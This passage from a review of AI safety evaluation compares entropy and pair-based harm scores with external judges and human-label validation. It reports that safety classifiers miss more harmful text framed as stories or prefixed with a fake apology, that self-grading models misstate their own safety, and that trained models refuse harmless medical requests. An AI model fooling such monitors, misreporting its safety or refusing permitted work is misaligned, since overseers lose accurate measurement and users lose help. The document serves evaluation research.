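| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.83 |

These are large differences between averages, but individual responses overlap considerably. If the values followed bell curves with equal spreads, a randomly chosen harmful response would have higher entropy than a random safe one in only 66% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Entropy levels also vary between models. Safe responses from Qwen2.5 3B averaged 0.911, not far below the 1.016 for harmful responses from Qwen2.5 7B, so a single cut-off would not work well for both.

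Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models intrinsically "know" when to refuse, but their theory attributes it to repeated training on refusals. This safety training concentrates a model's probability on a small set of refusal templates. A successful jailbreak pushes the model into text it has been trained on less, so its uncertainty rises.

If this explanation is right, entropy would not detect a fluent, confident harmful answer. The formula does not depend on what the response says, so a harmful answer in familiar wording would get the same low entropy as a familiar refusal. All four models had already learned to refuse, but a model trained on thousands of harmful answers would probably write those with low entropy too, and the score would count them as safe.

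Research on factual errors has found the same weakness. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy measures how confidently a model generates text, not whether the text is true. Models can produce made-up facts with low entropy, and a trained "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a correct answer. As training makes models say "I don't know" more often, entropy becomes less useful for detecting dishonesty.

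*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) examined models' reported confidence in their answers to clinical questions. Reported confidence differs from entropy, but it is relevant to whether models are uncertain when they give harmful answers. Clean evidence in the prompt made dangerous errors less frequent, but the models' confidence in the remaining high-risk and unsafe answers was still above 80%. More accurate models were no less confident when they were wrong.

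Entropy worked well as a training signal. Shen and colleagues had each model write several responses to each of 15,000 unlabeled prompts and rewarded the responses with lower entropy. The share of jailbreak attempts that Llama 3.1 8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered it to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%, so low entropy was evidently associated with refusal in this model.

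The training succeeded, but it lowers entropy by design, so low entropy in the trained model is no longer independent evidence of safety. Shen and colleagues also report that the models began to refuse some harmless questions, and that pushing entropy too low can make this worse. A score based on entropy alone would count those refusals as successes.

A score over labelled pairs handles confidence better. If a model becomes confident in an answer that a person has labelled harmful, the probability of that answer rises, and so does the harm score. But the pair has to contain something close to the model's actual wording, which brings back the problem that Razin and colleagues describe.

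### Safer and safe

A pair score measures which of two responses a model favours, and the favoured response may still be unsafe. Suppose someone asks how to break into an office. One response gives complete instructions, and the other leaves out only how to disable the alarm. A labeller would reasonably mark the incomplete instructions as safer. A model that strongly favours them would get an excellent score on this pair, although both responses help with a burglary.

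We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the score tracks harm, because a pair score depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 give the same score as rewards of −7 and −9. The DPO loss depends on the same difference, so nothing in training places the boundary between safe and unsafe at a reward of zero.

Adding absolute labels doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The cost model in Safe RLHF learns from comparisons of harmfulness and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, where a cost above zero means unsafe. Pandit and colleagues use a small example to show how the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

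The example has a very safe response with a fixed cost of −0.9 and a second response that is also safe but slightly more harmful. Let c be the second response's cost. The data contain N comparisons that rank the second response as more harmful, and K labels that call it safe. The parts of the loss that depend on c are:

loss(c) = −N log σ(c + 0.9) − K log σ(−c)

The comparisons reduce the loss when c rises further above −0.9, while the labels reduce it when c falls below zero. The two pressures balance where:

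K × σ(c) = N / (1 + e^(c + 0.9))

K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Four responses give 6 comparisons and 4 labels, or 1.5 comparisons per label. The effects of the comparisons and labels then balance at a cost of about −0.1, which is still on the safe side. Five responses give 10 comparisons and 5 labels, or 2 per label, and the balance point moves to about +0.1, so the model treats a response as unsafe even though every label is "safe".

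The example makes the strong assumptions that all ten comparisons repeat the same verdict and that the safest response's cost is fixed at −0.9. If training could lower that cost too, costs of −10 and −5 would satisfy both the comparisons and the labels almost perfectly. Training a real cost model can't adjust each response's cost separately, because the same parameters score thousands of responses, so the conflict could still arise. But the example shows that such errors are possible, not how common they are.

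Pandit and colleagues drop the comparisons and train a classifier on examples labelled safe or unsafe. They report that it agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. But the classifier is another external judge, so it does not help an evaluator who wants to rely only on the tested model's probabilities.

Even when one response in each pair is clearly safe and the other clearly harmful, a strong preference for the safe one may not mean the model is safe, because rare harmful outputs add up over many uses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers gave models 313 harmful requests and first took one response to each, with the model always picking the most probable token. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to only 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. More sampling could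 also change the ranking of models. One Llama model at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but no longer did after 1,000 samples per request.

Human preference and safety can also rank whole models differently. *Preferred, Not Safer* reports clinicians' votes on 26,804 comparisons, with harmlessness rated from −2 to +2 and a negative rating meaning a clinically meaningful failure. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B was near the bottom of the preference ranking but failed in only 6.8%.

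For the 12 models with published figures, the rank correlation between preference and failure rate is about 0.06, so a model's preference rank gives almost no information about how often its answers are harmful.

The clinicians chose the answer they had rated more harmful in only 4.0% of votes. So when the chosen answer wasn't rated less harmful, it was usually tied on harmlessness, and something else must have decided the vote. The researchers tested how well different features predicted the votes, using a measure of fit where 0 is no better than guessing. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. Safety did influence the clinicians, but presentation predicted their choices about as well.

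The study's failure rates are not directly comparable across models, because the models did not all answer the same questions and some faced difficult tasks with medical images. The clinicians also voted for the better answer overall, so the results aren't evidence against harm scores based on pairs labelled specifically for harmlessness.

A relative score is enough to show whether an update shifted a model towards harmful responses. To support a claim that the model is safe, an evaluator also needs labels for whether each response is acceptable in itself, and an estimate of how often the model produces unacceptable ones.

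### When the model grades itself

A developer comparing a model before and after training needs a fixed standard, which a model that grades itself may not provide.

Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, trained four AI medical assistants over five rounds. In each round, a model answered harmless and harmful medical requests, and a judge labelled each answer as accepting the request, responding with caution or refusing. These labels supplied the data for further training, partly with DPO. In one version of the experiment, the model labelled its own answers. The researchers compared these labels with GPT-4o mini's, which had agreed well with the researchers' own on 200 responses.

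The result depended on the model. Llama 3.2 3B's labels remained close to GPT-4o mini's throughout. Meditron 8B, which has extra training on medical texts, became much stricter, but its own labels understated the change. By those labels, it responded with caution or refusal to 61% of harmless requests after the first round and 41% after the fifth. A developer who saw only these figures would think the problem was shrinking, but Nghiem and colleagues concluded from GPT-4o mini's labels that the model was refusing more and more. They also report that Mistral 7B consistently overestimated its own safety.

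The results for Llama 3.1 8B show why such figures are hard to interpret. By the model's own labels, it met 21% of harmless requests with caution or refusal after the second round and 70% after the third. The increase could mean that its answers changed, that it began to label similar answers differently, or both. Nghiem and colleagues attribute the increase to a tendency, present before training, to label answers to harmless requests as too cautious. The models wrote their labels in words, but a model's grade of its own answers based on the probability of "Yes" would have the same problem.

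*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) found that models can also misjudge whether responses from their own family are refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of their own family's responses to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not. ChatGPT-5 agreed best with human annotators, but that comparison covered responses to only ten prompts. The open models agreed less with the annotators overall, so poor judgement may explain their errors better than leniency towards their own family.

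A separate judge helps but doesn't guarantee a stable standard. Nghiem and colleagues had the original Llama 3.2 3B judge Meditron and Mistral, and it overestimated how often they wrongly refused harmless requests. They then trained a copy of this judge to imitate GPT-4o mini. The copy matched 86% of GPT-4o mini's labels in a test, but during the experiment it underestimated the rate of wrong refusals by more than the original had overestimated it. A judge's errors can grow even when its parameters stay fixed, because the responses it judges keep changing.

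A pair score does not have the same defect, even though training changes the model that supplies the probabilities, because that change is what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose the average harmful preference over 500 pairs rises from 0.20 to 0.35 after training. The responses and labels do not change, so the whole increase comes from the model. This is how Nguyen could detect that training on narrow harmful advice had reversed a model's preference in the coin-flip test. If the retrained model had also decided which tasks were harmful, Nguyen might have missed the reversal.

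If the pairs and labels are fixed, a change in the score shows that the model has changed, but the cause may be something other than harmfulness. For example, training a model to write shorter answers could lower the probability of a long, polite refusal and so raise the harm score. An evaluator can check for this with control pairs, in which both responses are harmless but differ in length and tone in the same way as the safety pairs. If the score rises by 0.15 on the safety pairs and by 0.12 on the control pairs, most of the change is probably due to style.

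An implicit-reward score also needs a fixed reference model. Suppose two rounds of training each widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the safe and harmful responses by 10, and β is 0.1. With the original model as the reference, the margin is 1 after the first round and 2 after the second. If the developer instead uses the model from the first round as the reference for the second, the margin is 1 both times, and the second round appears to have made no further improvement.

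## What do external safety judges depend on?

An external judge grades what a model wrote, but the verdict also depends on the judge's instructions and training data and on the style of the response. Two judges can agree almost perfectly on whether a model refused a request and still give very different estimates of how often its answers are harmful.

### Prompted judges and safety classifiers

An evaluator can use a general-purpose model as a prompted judge by giving it a single prompt that contains a rubric (written criteria and a scale), the user's request and the response. The judge writes a label or a number, often after some reasoning, and a program extracts it. The evaluator can change the definition of harm by editing only the rubric.

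StrongREJECT is a rubric for grading responses to jailbreaks. The judge first marks whether the response refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific it is. A program turns these answers into a score between 0 and 1, so a response that complies but is vague gets a low score.

A safety classifier such as Llama Guard, WildGuard or ShieldGemma stores its definition of harm in its parameters. Developers collect requests and responses, label them under a written policy, and fine-tune a language model to reproduce the labels. Switching to a very different policy usually requires new training data.

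Some newer classifiers are more flexible. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy as part of its input and reasons about it before giving a label, so it works partly like a prompted judge. Most published tests cover older systems, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were the usual prompted judges until about 2025. Results for those two models are now mainly of historical interest.

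### Where the assumptions come from

The wording of the rubric can matter as much as the choice of judge. For *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same responses with four published rubrics. One, a 1-to-5 scale based on OpenAI's usage policies, is vague about whether a response has to be relevant or useful. With this rubric, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.66 to responses that only repeated the harmful request and 4.01 to harmful responses that began with a refusal and then complied. With the StrongREJECT rubric, the repetitions averaged about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

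A classifier's judgments depend on its training examples. Some jailbreaks ask for harmful material as negative examples for teaching, and the original Llama Guard gave the resulting harmful responses an average score of only 0.08 out of 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that classifiers need more varied jailbreak responses in their training data.

External judges can also miss harms that fall outside their list of categories. For example, a classifier trained only on categories like weapons and hate speech is unlikely to flag a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it.

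A classifier trained on another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes. For example, Nghiem and colleagues trained a judge to imitate GPT-4o mini, so the judge could at best reproduce GPT-4o mini's judgments of which refusals are unnecessary.

Putting the policy in the prompt does not fully solve these problems. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, both general-purpose and safety-specific. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. Anyone evaluating against an unusual policy therefore has to check that the judge applies it.

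A judge's own safety training can also make it refuse to grade harmful text. Claude's refusal to grade two items distorted the averages in the Manacá evaluation. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had a related problem in *It's Just a Small Weapon* when the provider of their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocked some of the text they submitted. They graded the blocked cases with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which barely changed their results. Leaving those cases out would have been riskier, because a provider is most likely to block the most harmful responses.

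### Simple word overlap against model judges

*HarmMetric Eval* tests whether judges can rank harmful responses above several kinds of harmless ones. The dataset has more than 3,500 pairs of requests and responses. For each harmful request, Yang and colleagues collected:

- four harmful responses, two from models without safety training and two from jailbroken models
- three safe responses: a refusal, a warning against the plan, and a redirection to something harmless
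- three irrelevant responses, which answer other harmful requests
- two useless responses, one repeating the request and one agreeing to help without giving any help

They also chose one further harmful response as a reference, for methods that compare texts.

The scoring rule is strict because it uses the lowest grade among the four harmful responses. The judge gets 0 for the request if that grade is no higher than the highest grade of any safe response, and at least 0.5 if it is higher. The score rises to 0.75 if the lowest harmful grade also ties with the highest grade among the irrelevant and useless responses, and to 1 if it exceeds all of their grades.

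Suppose a judge grades the harmful responses 5, 5, 4 and 4, the safe ones no higher than 2, and an empty promise to help 4. The lowest grade for a harmful response is higher than every safe response's grade but equal to the empty promise's, so the judge scores 0.75 on this request. Its overall score is the average over all requests.

The best existing method was ROUGE, a decades-old way of comparing texts by counting shared words. The most successful version reduces words to their stems and computes:

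ROUGE-1 recall = (reference words that also appear in the response) / (all words in the reference)

The table shows overall scores and scores on empty promises to help. The last two rows show judges that Yang and colleagues built in response to these results.

| Method | Type | Overall score | Score on empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | Word overlap | 0.823 | 0.976 |
| METEOR | Word overlap | 0.765 | 0.938 |
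| StrongREJECT rubric | GPT-4o | 0.750 | 0.632 |
| JailbreakBench rubric | GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.506 |
| ShieldGemma | Classifier | 0.484 | 0.100 |
| WildGuard | Classifier | 0.430 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifier | 0.392 | 0.331 |
| HarmJudge | GPT-4o with a new rubric | 0.786 | 0.679 |
| HarmClassifier | New classifier | 0.896 | 0.967 |

GPT-4o almost always scored harmful responses higher than safe ones, but it overrated the harmfulness of responses that sounded willing to help. The JailbreakBench rubric explicitly classifies an agreement without harmful content as safe, yet GPT-4o gave such responses an average of 0.96 out of 1. For a request about how to steal a neighbour's puppy, GPT-4o gave 0.67 to a response that described several methods and 1 to a single sentence that announced a step-by-step guide but included no steps.

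ROUGE avoids this mistake by counting the words a response shares with a harmful reference answer, without representing harm. If the reference has 200 words, "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" can match at most eight of them, for a score of 0.04, whereas a full answer might match 90 and score 0.45. A long warning about the same subject could also match many words, which may be why ROUGE did slightly worse at separating harmful responses from warnings (0.945) than from refusals (1.000). ROUGE also needs a harmful reference answer for every request, so it can't replace a judge in ordinary use.

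The classifiers' low scores partly reflect the scoring rule. A classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gets 0 for a request if it misses any of the four harmful responses. A classifier that caught each harmful response 87% of the time, independently of the others, would catch all four only 57% of the time. So a score of 0.43 doesn't mean WildGuard was wrong about most individual responses.

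The scores also depend on how Yang and colleagues define harm. Their irrelevant responses are harmful texts paired with the wrong request. Someone who asks about poison and receives a guide to burglary didn't get what they wanted, so under this definition the response is not harmful. A company moderating its chatbot would probably still want to block the burglary guide. ShieldGemma ranked harmful responses above safe ones almost perfectly but scored only 0.162 on irrelevant ones, so part of its low overall score comes from a different definition of harm.

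HarmJudge, the first of the two new judges, is GPT-4o with a revised version of the JailbreakBench rubric. The rubric uses the three criteria in Yang and colleagues' definition of harm (unsafe, relevant and useful), and it doesn't count content already in the request as useful. The judge can answer "Uncertain" if it can't determine whether the content is useful. The new rubric raised the overall score from 0.730 to 0.786, but GPT-4o still overrated many empty promises.

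To make HarmClassifier, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on only 300 examples. They labelled 200 of these with a number y between 0 and 1, calculated from the response's ROUGE score, and took the other 100 from human labels. Training minimised:

loss = −[ y log P(Yes) + (1 − y) log P(No) ]

P(Yes) is the probability that the classifier's first token is "Yes", meaning harmful, so a label of 0.9 trains it to give "Yes" a probability of about 0.9. HarmClassifier scored higher on this benchmark than ROUGE, which was already the best method there, and it doesn't need a reference answer. It could be expected to do well on the benchmark because it was trained on ROUGE scores. But it also agreed with human labels about as often as the best existing classifier on a separate dataset, so its advantage is probably not just an artefact of the benchmark.

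### Style and surface wording

A judge of harm should give the same verdict when the wording changes but the content does not. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this on four open classifiers, including the one released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They started with 50 harmful and 50 safe responses and used another model to rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the classifiers' verdicts, and these labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases.

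Bullet points made little difference, but stories made three of the four classifiers miss more harmful responses.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: story | Safe responses flagged: original | Safe responses flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
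| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so WildGuard's change is only five responses and may partly be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses, which is harder to attribute to chance. The three affected classifiers also flagged fewer safe responses, so they became more lenient towards stories in general.

This kind of leniency can make a change in style look like a safety improvement. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are harmful. With its error rates for the original style, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 42% of responses. If the model began writing every response as a story, the classifier would flag 29%, even though the true rate had not changed. Kaplan's argument that a judge's errors cancel in before-and-after comparisons fails here because the change in style alters the errors.

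Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied judges prompted to choose the safer of two responses. They tested 11 models from five families on 2,303 pairs of responses to requests about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that differed only in a superficial feature. For example, they added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The tweets stayed the same, so the correct verdict was a tie.

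Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose it over the original by a margin of 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Haiku by 67. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. The preference for apologies probably arises because chat models often apologise when they refuse, so apologies and safe responses tend to occur together in training data.

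Comparing near-identical responses exaggerates the practical effect, because any slight preference can decide the verdict. So Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared responses from different models, adding the apology to every response from one of them. The apology raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 10 to 13 points with four others. A 15-point shift would turn a 45% win rate into 60% and reverse the conclusion about which model is safer.

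The order of the responses had an even larger effect in this second test, shifting the win rate by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Evaluators can largely correct for this by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results. A preference for apologies has no equally simple correction. Longer wording, often considered a major source of bias, changed win rates by less than 2.5 points when the meaning stayed the same.

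Neither larger models nor judges that agreed more with people were consistently more robust. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may have smaller biases, but this would need to be tested. Wording also affects probability-based scores, as Razin and colleagues' tests with paraphrases showed.

### Agreement between judges

Three studies from 2026 had two judges grade the same material, with very different results. For *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models, and two judges labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as mental health counsellors in simulated conversations and had a second judge regrade every counsellor turn. Khursheed and colleagues regraded answers to 300 dangerous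 requests, most of them about crime or violence.

| Study | Judges | What they graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B | Unnecessary refusals | Kappa 0.847; correlation of rates 0.990 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B | Harmful compliance | Correlation of rates 0.356 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harm in counselling | Same verdict on 41% to 62% of turns |
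| Khursheed and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Harm in answers to dangerous requests | Kappa 0.88 |

These figures are not directly comparable because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance and the counselling figures do not. Two judges who each flagged half the turns at random would still agree about half the time. The best two of the eight counsellor models had agreement rates of 60% and 62%. If both judges flagged half the turns, those rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.20 and 0.24. The true kappas could be higher or lower, depending on how often each judge flagged a turn.

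The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas gives the clearest comparison because it used the same judges and instructions to measure both unnecessary refusal and harmful compliance. The judges estimated that Llama 3.1 8B unnecessarily refused 8.61% and 8.71% of harmless requests on one benchmark. Their estimates of its harmful compliance were 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. They disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help. The instructions described unsafe compliance in one sentence and gave no guidance on such cases, so each judge had to apply its own standard.

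The low correlation may also reflect how rare harmful compliance was. Most models had rates close to zero on several of the benchmarks, so a few borderline responses could change how the models rank. The disagreement still matters, because developers often want to measure small differences between low rates.

The counselling study and the study of dangerous requests differ in several ways that could explain the gap between their results, including the type of harm. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and the counsellor replies that some people do prefer natural approaches. This reply has a severity of 4 out of 5 on their scale, because the client might take it as approval to stop prescribed medication. A judge has to infer that risk, whereas the harm in instructions for making cocaine is obvious.

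The cut-off was also lower in the counselling study. Lee and colleagues counted a turn as harmful from level 2, labelled "minimal concern" on their scale. Khursheed and colleagues used level 3, which begins with serious non-violent crimes. They also averaged the grades of three answers to each request, which reduces the effect of any single odd verdict.

The way Lee and colleagues found their conversations may have lowered agreement further. A program revised the simulated client's approach up to five times, until GPT-4o mini graded the counsellor's behaviour as harmful. This favours conversations that GPT-4o mini flags, including any it flags by mistake, and a second judge would not necessarily make the same mistakes. It also makes the reported failure rates of 91% to nearly 100% depend heavily on one judge.

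Lee and colleagues regraded the turns to check whether GPT-4o mini favoured counsellor models from its own developer and found no sign that it did. They attribute the remaining disagreement to differences between the counsellor models. Such differences could explain why the judges agreed more on some models than on others, but not why they disagreed when grading the same turns.

The judges also differed in strength. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are small, inexpensive models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much more capable. None of these studies varied the judges, the rubric and the type of harm separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

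### Better judges and panels

An evaluator can reduce many of these errors. A clearer rubric improved GPT-4o's ranking of responses, and changes in style hardly affected Llama Guard 3. Two current judges from different developers also agreed closely (kappa of 0.88) when the rubric was specific and the harm was plain. Two judges can still share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

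Another remedy is to have a panel of judges vote. If three judges each make errors independently in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases, but if they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong in 10%. Models from different families are more likely to make different errors, which is a good reason to mix them.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of judges improved robustness and agreement with people, but even the best panels remained sensitive to superficial features. This is unsurprising for apologies, since nine of the 11 judges shared the same bias and would outvote the other two. Choosing judges with opposite biases, such as GPT-4o and Command R, could help more than adding members. Evaluators can also have people review only the responses on which a panel disagrees, which leaves them far fewer to read.

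The strongest argument for external judges is that they grade the model's own output. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, DPO training made models refuse less often, but a score based on the training pairs could have improved throughout. To detect the change, a judge reading freely generated responses would only have needed to identify refusals. The two judges in the 7.1-million-response audit agreed more closely on whether a model refused than on any other question.

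## How can either score be tested against human labels?

An evaluator can test a harm score by having people label responses for harm and checking how closely the score matches their labels. An external judge grades individual texts, so the evaluator can compare each grade with a person's label for the same text. A probability-based score describes a model's tendency, so the evaluator also has to compare it with how often people label that model's own responses harmful.

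### Deciding what the labels mean

Raters need a written definition of harm before they start. It should cover questions such as how to rate dangerous but irrelevant responses, like those in *HarmMetric Eval* by Yang and colleagues, and whether a garbled answer counts as safe.

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models, shows what can happen without a definition. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses and then picked the more harmful of two. The other response became the preferred one. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled about 4,200 of these preferred responses by hand, a random tenth of the total:

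- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were merely unhelpful. The model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or misunderstood it.
- 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

A model with high ranking accuracy on these pairs may therefore only be ranking nonsense above insults. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and other people might label differently, but small differences would not turn 11.8% into a majority.

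The problem of garbled answers is worse in languages that models write badly. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and used a separate label, "incidental non-assistance", for responses that fail to help only because they are incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. Without that label, a model could look very safe because it can barely write Wolof.

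If reviewers rate the safety of each response as well as comparing the two, an evaluator can separate pairs that contain a safe response from pairs in which both are unsafe. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers saw two responses side by side, with the models' names hidden and the order randomised. They rated the safety of each from 0 to 3 and ranked the two for helpfulness.

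### Choosing responses and raters

The responses should come from the models under study, because wording affects both kinds of score. A random sample from a well-behaved model contains few harmful responses, so evaluators often add some that a judge has flagged. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers drew 100 responses that GPT-4o mini had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe. Two of them labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each response. The judge agreed with their final labels on 93% of the responses, and most of its errors were harmful responses it had labelled safe.

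The researchers conclude that their reported rates of harm are mild underestimates, but the error could be large for a model with a low rate. Agreement of 93% on 200 responses means 14 errors. If most of these were harmful responses that the judge passed, at least 8 of the 100 passed responses were harmful. If the judge flags 5% of another model's responses and 8% of the rest are harmful, the true rate is about 12%, more than double the reported one. The agreement figure doesn't reflect this because the balanced sample gives flagged and passed responses equal weight.

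Raters should also work without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing. The human check in *AFRIGUARD* has the same weakness, because reviewers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba responses said whether they agreed with labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. Each language had three reviewers, who all checked the same 50 responses and another 100 each, giving 450 answers per language for each type of label. Agreement ranged from 87% to 96%. This is good evidence that the judge was not wildly wrong in these languages, but accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing one independently.

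Azime and colleagues chose this judge partly because it almost always returned a verdict. Claude Fable 5 returned none for 63% of the unsafe English prompts and 71% of those in African languages. A validation study should count such failures instead of dropping them.

### Measuring how much raters agree

The percentage of items on which two raters agree can be misleading when most responses are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

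kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge each label 90 of 100 responses safe, and their labels match on 90 of the 100. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is this low because they agree on only 5 unsafe responses and each flags another 5 that the other passes, so the judge misses half of the responses the person considers harmful.

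The opposite imbalance has the same effect. Lee and colleagues validated their counselling judge on 100 dialogue samples against independent verdicts from two experts. The judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of the samples, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge caught more than 90% of the harmful samples, so it was probably poor at recognising harmless ones.

Agreement between people is a useful baseline for a score's agreement with people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators label 90 responses, two per response. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used three annotators and 80 samples, and its judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

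A judge can pass this test and still make about as many errors as one person. If each person labels 90% of items correctly and their errors are independent, two people agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of items. A judge that matches this rate passes, but a perfect judge would agree with each person on 90%.

In a larger check, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses for *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages. Their average kappa with GPT-4o was 0.64, and it rose only to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. The researchers take this rise as a sign that many disagreements concern borderline cases, but its small size suggests most of the disagreement has other causes.

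For ratings on a scale, evaluators can measure reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses instead of noise. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same responses is a simple estimate of it. Reliability limits how well any score can do:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect harm score would correlate with them at only about 0.71, so a correlation of 0.60 would be a good result. Averaging ratings from more people raises this limit. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging four ratings would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the limit to 0.89.

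Averaging the ratings treats disagreement as noise, but raters may also have different standards. If half of them consider a crude joke harmful and the other half don't, the average is a middling rating that nobody gave, and adding raters won't resolve the disagreement. In such cases, publishing the split and comparing the score with each group's ratings separately is more informative.

### Comparing a score with the labels

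The right statistic depends on the labels. If people labelled responses as harmful or harmless, an evaluator can use the AUC, which is the chance that a harmful response scores higher than a harmless one. The AUC needs no cut-off, so it can also be used to compare scores on different scales.

If people ranked the items, Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

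Suppose people rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the score ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

If the scores are meant to be probabilities, they should also be calibrated, meaning they match the share of responses people label harmful. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator groups responses by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share labelled harmful in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

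A well-calibrated judge can still be bad at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a judge whose score is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a response is harmful. On 1,609 human-labelled responses, its calibration error was 0.014, but its F1 was 0.768, where 1 is perfect. People had labelled 267 of the responses harmful, so a judge that gave every response a score of 0.166 (267/1,609) would have had no calibration error, even though its scores could not separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

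Probability-based scores usually need an extra step before anyone can read them as a rate of harmful responses, because they measure a preference between two fixed texts. An evaluator could link the score to the rate by sampling several responses to each request, having people label them, and fitting a curve from the score to the share labelled harmful. The curve then needs testing on new requests. Small samples make the observed share noisy. With ten responses to a request and a true harmful rate of 10%, the observed share will often be 0% or 20%.

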